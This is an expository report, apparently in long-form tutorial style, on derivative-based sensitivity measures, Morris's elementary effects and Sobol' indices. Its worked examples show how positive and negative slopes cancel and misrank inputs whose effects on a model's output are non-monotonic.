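# Derivative-based sensitivity measures and why they misrank inputs with non-monotonic effects

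## What it means to rank a model's inputs by importance

A derivative-based sensitivity measure scores how much one input matters to the output of a mathematical model. An analyst computes it by finding how steeply the output responds to that input at many different settings of the model, then averaging those slopes. These measures take little computation, so modellers use them to sort through long lists of inputs. But if an input raises the output over part of its range and lowers it over another part, the rising and falling slopes cancel in a plain average, and an input that matters a great deal can score zero. Averaging the absolute or squared slopes removes the cancellation but may still rank the inputs in the wrong order.

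To call a ranking wrong, we need an independent definition of the right one. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty of a model's output. In this field, a widely accepted candidate for the right ranking is the one given by the total Sobol' index, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol'. An input's total Sobol' index is the share of the output's variance that it contributes, either alone or through interactions with other inputs.

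*Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several reasons for ranking a model's inputs. One is to learn which inputs have the most influence. Another is to find inputs that matter so little that the modeller can fix them at a reasonable value. A third is to decide where better data would help most. The paper's test cases ranged from a river model with six parameters to a crop model with around 200, where it helps a lot to know which parameters can be fixed.

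### Slopes at a point, effects over a range

In this report, a model is a function $f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ that turns $n$ input numbers into one output number. The modeller does not know the inputs exactly, so they give each one a range and a probability distribution. We assume the inputs are independent, meaning that knowing the value of one gives no information about the others.

The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Local sensitivity analysis compares the sizes of these derivatives at a single point, usually the best guess for every input. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) describes this as historically the first approach and dates the rise of global methods, which cover the whole range of every input, to the late 1980s.

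A small made-up function is enough to drive the two apart. Call it the three-input example:

$$f = x_1 + 8\left(x_2-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 0.1\sin(40\pi x_3)$$

Each input is uniform on $[0,1]$. The effect of $x_1$ is monotonic, meaning it never changes direction, and the output rises by 1 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1. The effect of $x_2$ is non-monotonic, since the output falls by 2 as $x_2$ goes from 0 to ½ and then rises by 2 as $x_2$ goes from ½ to 1. The effect of $x_3$ is also non-monotonic but much smaller, with twenty full waves that each measure 0.2 from trough to crest.

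At the midpoint, where every input equals ½, the derivatives are 1 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and $4\pi$, about 12.6, for $x_3$. A local analysis would rank $x_3$ first and $x_2$ last, even though $x_2$ can shift the output further than the other two combined. This happens because the midpoint lies at the bottom of the valley that $x_2$ traces, where the slope is zero, and on a steep part of the ripple. The derivatives correctly describe the effect of a tiny change at that point but are a poor guide to the output further away, which is why Kucherenko, in *The history of Derivative based Global Sensitivity Analysis*, calls partial derivatives at a nominal point reliable only for linear models.

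Non-monotonic effects also occur in less artificial models. Iooss and Lemaître analyse a simplified flood model in which one output is the cost of a dyke that protects an industrial site. A taller dyke lowers flooding and upkeep costs, but above eight metres, extra height also raises construction costs. When they fitted a linear model to 100 runs, dyke height explained about 0% of the variance in cost, but their variance-based analysis put its total share at about 18%.

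### Splitting up the variance

The variance of the output is its mean squared distance from its own average, taken over all the values the inputs might have. To share it out among the inputs, analysts use the ANOVA decomposition (the name is short for "analysis of variance"), which writes the function as a sum of pieces:

$$f = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots + f_{12\dots n}(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

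Here $f_0$ is the overall mean of the output, and $f_i$ is the average output at a given value of $x_i$, minus $f_0$. Similarly, $f_{ij}$ is the average output at given values of $x_i$ and $x_j$, minus $f_0$, $f_i$ and $f_j$, which leaves only the joint effect of the two inputs. The pieces for larger groups of inputs are defined the same way, and there are $2^n$ pieces in all.

This construction has a useful consequence. Every piece except $f_0$ averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, so the product of two different pieces also averages to zero. Squaring $f - f_0$ and taking the mean therefore wipes out all the cross terms and leaves only the squares:

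$$D = \sum_i D_i + \sum_{i<j} D_{ij} + \dots + D_{12\dots n}$$

where $D$ is the variance of the output and each term on the right is the variance of one piece. Nothing in the argument requires $f$ to be straight or monotonic. That was part of the early appeal: Saltelli and Sobol' (1995), in *Sensitivity analysis for nonlinear mathematical models*, applied the method to non-monotonic models of four and eight variables where other available methods did not work.

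This split gives two indices for each input. The first-order Sobol' index, $S_i = D_i/D$, is the share of variance due to $x_i$ on its own. The total Sobol' index, $S_i^{\mathrm{tot}}$, is the sum of every term with $i$ in its subscript, divided by $D$, so it also includes the interactions between $x_i$ and other inputs.

An input can affect the output only through interactions. For the function $(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)$, averaging over either input gives zero whatever the value of the other, so both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol', 2001) gives a more physical example, a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. If the important substances are compounds that contain both, each element alone may account for very little. Interactions can also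 change the ranking. In the flood model, the river's downstream level has a larger first-order index for cost than the Strickler coefficient, which describes the roughness of the riverbed (18.3% against 15.9%), but a smaller total index (22.9% against 25.3%).

Computing $2^n$ pieces would be hopeless for a large model, but the total index does not require it. Sobol' proves a formula that needs only pairs of model runs:

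$$S_i^{\mathrm{tot}} = \frac{1}{2D}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a random point, and $\mathbf{x}'$ is the same point with a fresh random value for $x_i$ alone. The analyst runs the model at both points, squares the difference in output, averages over many pairs and halves the result. Halving is needed because the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. For $x_1$ in the three-input example, the mean squared difference between two draws is 1/6, and half of that is 1/12, the variance of a uniform variable on $[0,1]$.

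The formula compares outputs at points that may be far apart and does not use slopes. It counts a fall in the output as much as a rise, so the two sides of the valley in $x_2$ do not cancel. A steep slope matters only to the extent that it changes the output between the points compared. The ripple in $x_3$ reaches a slope of 12.6, but redrawing $x_3$ never changes the output by more than 0.2.

We can calculate the variances in the three-input example without simulation. The variance of $(x_2-\tfrac12)^2$ is $1/80 - 1/144 = 1/180$, and the factor of 8 multiplies that by 64. A sine wave over whole periods has variance ½, and the factor of 0.1 reduces it to 0.005. The total variance is about 0.444.

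| Input | Effect on the output | Variance | Total Sobol' index | Slope at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | rises by 1 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 0.188 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | falls by 2, then rises by 2 | 64/180 ≈ 0.356 | 0.801 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | twenty small waves | 0.005 | 0.011 | 12.6 |

The function is a sum of one-input terms, so its inputs don't interact, and each input's first-order and total indices are equal. The true order of importance is $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_3$, but the slopes at the midpoint give the reverse order.

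### Why this yardstick, and what it leaves out

A misranking is an order of inputs that differs from the order of their total Sobol' indices. One reason to use the total index as the standard is that it cannot miss an influential input the way the derivative at the midpoint misses $x_2$. Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009) note in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices* that the total index is zero if and only if the output does not depend on the input.

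The total index also predicts the error from freezing an input. If a modeller freezes one input at a randomly chosen value and lets the rest vary, the mean squared error this introduces, as a fraction of the output variance, is on average twice the input's total index. Kucherenko cites this result as the basis for fixing unimportant inputs. In the three-input example, freezing $x_3$ introduces an error of about 2% of the variance. Freezing $x_2$ introduces about 160%, which is worse than the 100% from always predicting the model's mean.

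Variance-based indices have also become a reference among practitioners, as Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2017) observe in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index*. Other methods often agree with them. Newman and colleagues ran several kinds of global methods, including one based on elementary effects (slopes measured over a finite step), on three environmental simulators and found the rankings broadly similar. Misranking is a risk with particular kinds of function, and many models will never have this problem.

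The total index measures only how much an input contributes to output variance, not the direction of its effect. A score of 0.801 for $x_2$ is compatible with a valley, a hill or a straight line, so the score does not show whether raising $x_2$ will raise the output. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) treats the direction of an effect as a separate question from importance. It shows that if an input's average effect changes direction, the model is certainly non-monotonic, but a steady average effect does not prove the model monotonic, because the averaging may have hidden a reversal.

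A measure that misranks inputs by their contribution to variance can still be useful for other purposes. An engineer who runs a plant at one fixed setting may want to know what a small disturbance would do, which is a local question. If that setting is the midpoint of the three-input example, $x_3$ is the input to watch, and its derivative of 12.6 is the right number to use. An average of signed slopes also indicates the overall direction of an input's effect, which the total index does not.

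An importance ranking depends on the input distributions as well as the model, and Newman and colleagues found the choice of parameter ranges particularly critical for every method they tried. If $x_1$ ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, its variance would be 1/3, almost equal to the 0.356 of $x_2$, even though the function would be the same. A poorly chosen range can therefore distort a ranking as much as a poor measure can.

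Variance is sometimes a poor summary of how an output varies, as Iooss and Lemaître point out, and some analysts prefer indices that compare whole distributions. Splitting the variance cleanly also requires independent inputs. When inputs are correlated, the ordinary ANOVA decomposition fails, and *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explores a different way of dividing the variance. Even with independent inputs, total indices can add up to more than 1, because each interaction counts once for every input in it. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, regard that as a loss of interpretability, but it does little harm when the goal is to rank inputs.

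### The cost of the total index

The more pressing objection is the number of model runs required. In the standard design, the analyst draws two independent samples of $N$ points and runs the model on both. Then, for each input, the analyst runs the model on a copy of the first sample in which that input takes its values from the second. Estimating the first-order and total indices together therefore takes $N(n+2)$ runs for $n$ inputs.

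$N$ has to be large because the error of a random-sampling estimate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Iooss and Lemaître report that estimating one input's index to within 10% can take 10,000 model runs. With $N$ = 10,000, the three-input example would need 50,000 runs and a model with 100 inputs would need just over a million. If each run takes one minute and they run one after another, that is about five weeks for the small model and nearly two years for the large one. Sobol' and Kucherenko consider direct estimation impractical without parallel computing once a single run takes more than several minutes.

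One way to reduce the number of model runs is to fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, and compute the sensitivity indices from that. Francom and Nachtsheim did this for a ten-input model of how metals deform. Their emulator, built from 1,000 runs, gave indices that matched those from a conventional method that used two million runs. But the emulator has to be accurate, and the number of runs needed to train it grows with the number of inputs.

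Reverse-mode algorithmic differentiation saves computation by working backwards through a program's arithmetic to find the derivatives for all the inputs at once. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, report that this takes at most four to six times as much computation as a single model run, however many inputs there are. By comparison, the standard design for Sobol' indices takes 102 runs per sample point for a model with 100 inputs.

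## How average derivatives and elementary effects are computed

A derivative at one point describes only that point, so an obvious remedy is to average derivatives over many points. The average derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$ is

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where the average runs over the distributions of all the inputs at once. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, define it this way for independent random inputs. To estimate it, an analyst draws $N$ random points, finds the derivative at each one and takes the mean, signs included.

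In the three-input example, $f = x_1 + 8(x_2-\tfrac12)^2 + 0.1\sin(40\pi x_3)$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1 everywhere. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $16(x_2-\tfrac12)$, which rises linearly from −8 to 8 and averages 0. For $x_3$ it is $4\pi\cos(40\pi x_3)$, which averages 0 over each full period. The average derivatives are 1, 0 and 0, although $x_2$ accounts for 80% of the variance.

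An average derivative has units of output per unit of input. If $x_1$ ranged from 0 to 2, its average derivative would still be 1, even though it would contribute four times as much variance. Analysts can avoid this by mapping every input onto $[0,1]$ before differentiating, which would double the derivative of $x_1$ here.

### The same average in regression

Statisticians and economists use the same quantity under the names average marginal effect and average partial effect. Hirshberg and Wager (2018), in *Debiased Inference of Average Partial Effects in Single-Index Models*, write it as

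$$\tau_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{dX_j}\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\right]$$

Here $Y$ is an observed outcome, such as whether a patient falls ill, and $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ is the average outcome among people with characteristics $X$. The formula matches $w_i$, but the statistician doesn't know the function inside it and has to estimate it from data. The average also runs over the population that produced the data, whereas a modeller doing sensitivity analysis chooses the input distributions.

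In a linear regression without interactions, the marginal effect is the coefficient. Hirshberg and Wager study models for yes-or-no outcomes of the form $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \Psi(X^T\theta)$, where $\Psi$ is a rising S-shaped curve such as the logistic. By the chain rule, $\tau_j$ is $\theta_j$ times the average slope of that curve. The slope is never negative, so each person's marginal effect has the same sign as $\theta_j$ and the effects don't cancel when averaged. The logistic curve is never steeper than ¼, so a coefficient of −0.1, which they use in a simulation, implies an average effect between −0.025 and 0. Marginal effects can cancel once a model includes, for example, both age and the square of age.

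Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) point out in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* that "marginal effect" can mean either a derivative or a forward difference, which is the change in the prediction when one input rises by a set amount (usually one unit). Some analysts also report the marginal effect at the means, a single derivative calculated with every input at its average. In the three-input example, this again gives the misleading midpoint slopes.

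The choice between derivatives and differences matters a great deal for models such as random forests. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its prediction is constant within regions of the input space and jumps between them. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and only a finite change in an input can capture a jump.

### Finding the derivatives

For a model that is a short formula, an analyst can differentiate by hand. Most simulators are long programs, and the simplest approach is to nudge one input and rerun the program:

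$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\delta,\dots,x_n)-f(\mathbf{x})}{\delta}$$

This is a forward difference with a small step $\delta$. It takes one run at the base point and one more for each input, so $N$ points take $N(n+1)$ runs. A central difference compares the outputs at $x_i+\delta$ and $x_i-\delta$, which is more accurate but takes about twice as many runs.

Forward differences need about as many model evaluations per sample point as the standard design for Sobol' indices, so they save computation only if $N$ is smaller. Kucherenko and Iooss report that derivative-based measures generally need fewer points to converge.

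If the step is too large, the function's curvature makes the difference quotient inaccurate. For $x_2$ in the three-input example, a forward difference is off by exactly $8\delta$ at every point, so a step of 0.01 gives an error of 0.08. A central difference is exact for a quadratic. If the step is too small, the two outputs agree in most of their digits, and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes how rounding error takes over as the step shrinks, and *The Stan Math Library* (2015) puts the best precision usually attainable at about $10^{-7}$, compared with roughly $10^{-14}$ for the underlying arithmetic.

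An error of $10^{-7}$ would hardly change a sensitivity ranking. Imprecise simulator output is a greater danger, and can occur, for example, when the simulator stops an iterative calculation early. Kucherenko and Iooss use a step of $10^{-5}$ in one of their tests. With that step, if each output were wrong by up to 0.0001, the calculated slope could be wrong by as much as 20.

Automatic differentiation (another name for algorithmic differentiation) needs no step. A program is a sequence of additions, multiplications, sines and other elementary operations, each with a known derivative, and the chain rule combines them. Here is the reverse mode at work on the three-input example at $x_2 = \tfrac34$:

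- Going forwards, the program computes $a = x_2 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, then $a^2 = \tfrac1{16}$, then $8a^2 = \tfrac12$, and adds the other two terms.
- Going backwards, the output changes at the same rate as $8a^2$, so it changes 8 times as fast as $a^2$ and $8 \times 2a = 4$ times as fast as $a$. Since $a$ moves one-for-one with $x_2$, the derivative for $x_2$ is 4.
- The same backward pass gives 1 for $x_1$ and $4\pi\cos(40\pi x_3)$ for $x_3$.

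Reverse mode needs little computation, a property known as the "cheap gradient principle", which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces to an observation by Phil Wolfe. Machine-learning researchers know the same algorithm as backpropagation. Its use in sensitivity analysis is not new. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, a Russian school led by Yu. Evtushenko applied such formulas to complex engineering systems.

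*Automatic Differentiation in ROOT* (2020), which adds the technique to a data-analysis package for particle physics, reports that a gradient takes at most four times the computation of the original function, against $2n$ times for central differences with $n$ inputs. In tests on functions with 5 to 20,480 inputs, reverse mode was about $n/4$ times faster for a simple sum and about $n/25$ times faster for a function with more expensive operations. At 20,480 inputs, those ratios work out to roughly 5,000 and 800.

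Reverse mode saves little computation when there are few inputs. For the three-input example, forward differences take four runs per point, and reverse mode can require as much computation.

Reverse mode requires the computer to store the program's intermediate values or recompute them during the backward pass, which can be a burden for a long simulation. It also requires source code in a form that the software can differentiate. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), finite differences are now mainly useful for differentiating black-box functions with few inputs and for checking gradient code. These uses don't cover a slow black-box simulator with a hundred inputs.

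### Morris's design

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris published a method for models of this kind in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. Instead of many tiny steps, it takes a few large ones, scattered over the whole range of the inputs. The unit of measurement is the elementary effect:

$$EE_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_n)-f(\mathbf{x})}{\Delta}$$

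This is a forward difference in which $\Delta$ is a large part of the input's range. The procedure goes as follows.

1. Rescale every input to $[0,1]$ and restrict it to $p$ evenly spaced levels. With $p=4$ the levels are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.
2. Choose an even $p$ and set the step to $\Delta = p/(2(p-1))$. With four levels, $\Delta = \tfrac23$.
3. Pick a random grid point to start from, a random order for the inputs, and a direction for each input that keeps it inside $[0,1]$.
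4. Move the inputs by $\Delta$ one at a time in that order, without moving any of them back. The resulting path of $n+1$ points is a trajectory.
5. Run the model at every point on the trajectory. Each consecutive pair of runs gives the elementary effect of the input that moved between them.
6. Repeat from $r$ independent random starts. For each input, compute the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its $r$ elementary effects.

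The formula for $\Delta$ makes the sampling even across levels. The step spans half the levels, so each level in the lower half has one partner in the upper half. On the four-level grid, 0 pairs with ⅔ and ⅓ pairs with 1. A step of ⅓ would create three pairs, and ⅓ and ⅔ would each belong to two of them, so the design would sample those levels more often than 0 and 1.

One possible trajectory for the three-input example starts at $(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ and increases $x_2$, then decreases $x_3$, then increases $x_1$.

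| Run | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Output | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ | 0.309 | |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | ⅔ | 2.087 | 2.67 for $x_2$ |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.000 | 0.13 for $x_3$ |
| 4 | ⅔ | 1 | 0 | 2.667 | 1 for $x_1$ |

Between runs 2 and 3, $x_3$ falls by ⅔ and the output falls by 0.087, so the analyst divides −0.087 by −⅔ and gets a positive elementary effect.

Runs 2 and 3 are each used in two elementary effects, so a trajectory gives $n$ effects from $n+1$ runs, where separate pairs would need $2n$. The full design of $r$ trajectories requires $r(n+1)$ runs. Boukouvalas, Gosling and Maruri-Aguilar (2014) report in *An efficient screening method for computer experiments* that Morris used only three or four trajectories in his own examples. Later work typically uses 10 to 50. Ten trajectories for a model with 100 inputs take 1,010 runs. At a minute per run, that is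 about 17 hours, compared with nearly two years for the Sobol' design with 10,000 sample points, although ten trajectories give a much rougher answer.

Because there are so few trajectories, their placement affects how well they cover the input space. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, generate 500 to 1,000 candidate trajectories and keep the ten or so that lie farthest apart. This improves coverage without adding model runs.

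Rescaling needs some care when the inputs have physical units. Rutjens, Band and colleagues observe in *Elementary effects for models with dimensional inputs of arbitrary type and range* that modellers have used the method almost exclusively with dimensionless inputs. If $x_1$ ran from 0 to 2, a step of ⅔ on the rescaled axis would be 4/3 in the original units. Dividing the change in output by ⅔ gives an elementary effect of 2, which reflects the wider range. Dividing it by 4/3 gives 1, so the score no longer reflects the wider range.

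### How Morris read μ and σ

Morris wanted to sort inputs into three groups: those with negligible effects, those with linear and additive effects, and those with non-linear effects or interactions. If the output changes linearly with an input, at a rate that does not depend on the other inputs, every elementary effect of that input is the same, so $\sigma$ is zero and $\mu$ is the slope. If the elementary effects vary, the output is non-linear in that input or the input interacts with another.

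Morris therefore plotted $\sigma$ against $\mu$, with one dot per input. In *One-at-a-Time Designs for Estimating Elementary Effects of Simulator Experiments*, Sun, Santner and Dean (2013) summarise how to read the plot. A dot near the origin represents an inactive input. A large $\mu$ with a small $\sigma$ means a strong linear effect. A large $\sigma$ means non-linearity or interaction, whether $\mu$ is large or small.

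On the four-level grid, the three-input example has 32 elementary effects per input. But its inputs don't interact, so the effect of a step depends only on where that input starts. There are just two cases to work out for each one:

| Input | Effect, 0 to ⅔ | Effect, ⅓ to 1 | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | −2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 |
| $x_3$ | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

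Ranked by $\mu$ alone, $x_1$ comes first and $x_2$ last, behind an input that contributes 1% of the variance. The pair of numbers does better. It correctly shows $x_1$ as linear, and the large $\sigma$ for $x_2$ is a warning not to discard it. Campolongo and her co-authors make the same point in general: when a model is non-monotonic, an analyst has to look at $\mu$ and $\sigma$ together. (They also propose $\mu^*$, the mean of the absolute elementary effects, as a single number to rank by.)

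Together, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ cannot distinguish curvature from interaction. The function $(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)$ is linear in each input when the other is fixed, yet on the same grid both inputs have a $\mu$ of 0 and a $\sigma$ of 0.37, the same pattern as the valley in $x_2$.

The table also covers the complete grid, whereas a real study samples only $r$ effects per input. Each sampled effect of $x_2$ is equally likely to be −2.67 or 2.67. With four trajectories, the estimate of $\mu$ is 0 with probability 3/8, ±1.33 with probability 1/2 and ±2.67 with probability 1/8. There is therefore a 5/8 chance that $x_2$ ranks above $x_1$ on the size of the estimated $\mu$, only because of sampling error. That chance drops to about 34% with ten trajectories and to under 1% with fifty. More trajectories make this ranking worse because they bring the estimate closer to the true mean of zero.

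Small samples can also give a misleading $\sigma$. In one case out of eight, all four effects of $x_2$ have the same sign, so the estimated $\sigma$ is 0 and the valley looks like a steep straight line. mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, a guide to the method for emulator users, advises against using fewer than ten trajectories for models with more than about ten inputs.

Even so, very small designs have succeeded on harder problems. Morris's test function has 20 inputs, of which ten matter, and he used four trajectories, or 84 runs. Sun and colleagues built a similar design of the same size, with random step lengths. Their plot and Morris's both separate the ten active inputs from the ten inactive ones, and both distinguish the three active inputs whose effects are nearly linear. Francom and Nachtsheim applied Morris's method to their ten-input metal model with 44 runs. Inputs 6, 3 and 7 stood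 out, and these three also have the largest first-order Sobol' indices.

### From steps to slopes

Elementary effects and derivatives are more closely related than the two procedures suggest. The change in output over a step is the integral of the slope along it, so dividing by the length of the step gives the average slope:

$$EE_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_0^{\Delta}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_1,\dots,x_i+t,\dots,x_n)\,dt$$

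An elementary effect is therefore the average derivative over one step. When $x_2$ moves from 0 to ⅔, the derivative rises linearly from −8 to 2.67, so its average is −2.67, the elementary effect in the table.

Now let the step shrink, and let the starting points range over the whole of $[0,1]$ instead of a fixed grid. Each elementary effect approaches the derivative at its starting point, so $\mu$ approaches the average derivative $w_i$. The standard deviation has a limit as well, which *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) gives as

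$$\sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]-\mu_i^2$$

In the three-input example, the limits of $\mu$ are 1, 0 and 0, and the limits of $\sigma$ are 0, 4.62 and 8.89. The $\sigma$ of $x_3$ was tied for the lowest on the four-level grid but is the highest in the limit, because tiny steps capture the steep sides of the ripple and large steps skip over them.

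Boukouvalas and colleagues computed both versions for a function of five inputs, showing how far estimates from a very small design can be from the limit. With a step of 5/9 and two trajectories (12 runs), they estimated a $\mu$ of 4.66 and a $\sigma$ of 0.27 for one strongly non-linear input, while the exact integrals are 6.62 and 7.42. The same runs gave exactly the right values for an input with a purely linear effect and for one that the function does not use.

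Software does not always use the step that Morris recommended, which is half the number of grid levels. R Documentation's *Morris's Elementary Effects Screening Method*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, gives a default step of one level. On the four-level grid, that default would change the elementary effects of $x_2$ to −5.33, 0 and 5.33, and those of $x_3$ to −0.26, 0.52 and −0.26. The $\mu$ of $x_3$ would then be 0 instead of 0.13.

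Kucherenko and Iooss regard the large step as one of the method's main drawbacks, because it cannot correctly capture effects on a scale much finer than $\Delta$. This does no harm in the three-input example, since the ripple in $x_3$ is unimportant. But if the sine were multiplied by 2 instead of 0.1, $x_3$ would account for 82% of the variance. On a six-level grid, where $\Delta$ is 0.6, every step in $x_3$ would span exactly twelve full waves, so both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for $x_3$ would be zero however many trajectories the analyst ran.

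## Why a derivative that changes sign cancels in the average

Shrinking Morris's step towards zero removes the risk of jumping over a fine ripple, but the positive and negative slopes of the valley in $x_2$ still cancel. However accurately the analyst computes it, the average derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero, because integrating the derivative gives the difference in output between the two ends of the range, and here the outputs at the two ends are equal.

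### Uniform inputs: only the endpoints count

Hold every input except $x_i$ at some setting $\mathbf{z}$, and average the derivative as $x_i$ runs from 0 to 1. For a uniform input this average is a plain integral, and integrating a slope gives back the change in height:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i = f(1,\mathbf{z})-f(0,\mathbf{z})$$

Here $f(1,\mathbf{z})$ is the output when $x_i = 1$ and the other inputs are at $\mathbf{z}$. Averaging over the other inputs gives the average derivative:

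$$w_i = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\left[f(1,\mathbf{z})-f(0,\mathbf{z})\right]$$

The average derivative $w_i$ depends only on the function's values at $x_i = 0$ and $x_i = 1$. In the three-input example, $f = x_1 + 8(x_2-\tfrac12)^2 + 0.1\sin(40\pi x_3)$, the second term equals 2 at both ends of the range of $x_2$, so $w_2 = 0$. It would still be 0 if the coefficient were 800 instead of 8. The sine term is 0 at both ends of the range of $x_3$, so $w_3 = 0$ too, and only $x_1$ has a nonzero score.

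Kucherenko calls this the cancellation effect. It occurs for every input of the g-function, a standard test problem that multiplies together factors of the form $(|4x_i-2|+a_i)/(1+a_i)$. Each factor is a V with arms of equal height, so its negative and positive slopes cancel. In the eight-input version that Kucherenko and Song use, all eight average derivatives are zero, although the total Sobol' indices range from 0.788 down to about 0.0001.

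Morris's $\mu$ uses more than the two endpoints, but it has much the same weakness. His recommended step pairs the lower levels of the grid with the upper ones, so $\mu$ over the complete grid is the mean output on the upper levels minus the mean output on the lower levels, divided by $\Delta$. Any effect that is symmetric about the middle of the range therefore gives $\mu = 0$, which is why $\mu$ ranks $x_2$ last on the four-level grid.

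The endpoint formula can also overrate an input. Suppose we replace the sine in the example with $x_3^{100}$, which stays below 0.01 until $x_3$ reaches about 0.95 and then rises steeply to 1. Its average derivative is 1, the same as that of $x_1$, but it contributes only about 1% of the output variance. Nothing cancels here, since the effect is monotonic. The score is misleading because the function's values near the top of the range are so unlike its values elsewhere.

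Because the average derivative depends only on the ends of the range, a small change to the range can affect it greatly. The output falls by 0.72 from one end to the other if $x_2$ runs from 0 to 0.9, but rises by 0.72 if $x_2$ runs from 0.1 to 1. Two analysts using these ranges would disagree about the direction of the effect, even though they were studying the same function.

### Normal inputs: only the linear part counts

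For an input with some other density $p(x)$, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(X)] = \int f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \Big[f(x)\,p(x)\Big]_{\text{ends}} - \int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx$$

A uniform density is flat, so $p' = 0$ and only the end term is left. A normal density does the reverse. It fades to nothing in both directions, so the end term vanishes unless $f$ grows extremely fast. Its derivative is $p'(x) = -(x-m)\,p(x)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$, where $m$ is the mean. Substituting this gives

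$$\mathbb{E}[f'(X)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(X-m)f(X)]}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

This is Stein's identity, named after the statistician Charles Stein. The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares line through a plot of output against input, so for a normal input the average derivative measures only the linear trend.

Whether positive and negative slopes cancel depends on the input distribution as well as on the function. For example, $x^3 - 3x$ falls between −1 and 1 and rises everywhere else. Its derivative is $3x^2 - 3$, which averages $3 - 3 = 0$ for a standard normal input, because most of the probability lies between −1 and 1, where the slope is negative. If the input were uniform on $[-3,3]$, the function would rise from −18 to 18 over that range, and its average derivative would be $36/6 = 6$.

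The regression slope and the average derivative can differ when the input is not normal. In *Optimally weighted average derivative effects*, Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt (2023) prove that the least-squares slope is always a weighted average of derivatives, with nonnegative weights that all equal 1 when the input is normal. For a uniform input on $[0,1]$, their formula gives the weight $6x(1-x)$, which is 1.5 in the middle and 0 at the ends.

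Regression can therefore detect some effects that the average derivative misses. One full sine wave, $\sin(2\pi x)$, has an average derivative of 0 but a regression slope of −1.91, and the fitted line explains 61% of its variance. Regression still misses the effect of $x_2$, because the slopes cancel even after weighting. The linear fit in the flood model missed the effect of the dyke's height for the same reason.

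Some regression methods depend on the slopes not cancelling. A single-index model, $Y = g(\beta^T X) + \text{noise}$, generalises the logistic models described earlier by letting $g$ be an unknown curve. The average derivatives are again the coefficients $\beta$ times the mean slope $\mathbb{E}[g']$, so they give the direction of $\beta$ as long as that mean is not zero. Klyne and Shah (2023) say in *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning* that this was the original reason for studying average derivatives. When the inputs are normally distributed, Stein's identity implies that an ordinary linear regression also finds the direction of $\beta$, even though the model is not linear.

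All of this fails if $\mathbb{E}[g'] = 0$. For the output $(a+3b)^2$ with independent standard normal inputs $a$ and $b$, both average derivatives and both regression slopes are zero, so they don't show that $b$ has three times the weight. Theorists often rule such cases out by assumption. Agrawalla, Balasubramanian and Ghosal (2023) do this in *Statistical Inference for Linear Functionals of Online SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* when they extend their results on stochastic gradient descent, which fits a model one observation at a time, to single-index models. They call the condition very mild and note that logistic regression satisfies it. That is fair for a curve that only rises, but a sensitivity analyst usually doesn't know the shape of the response in advance, so the assumption would be much harder to defend.

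### Partial cancellation

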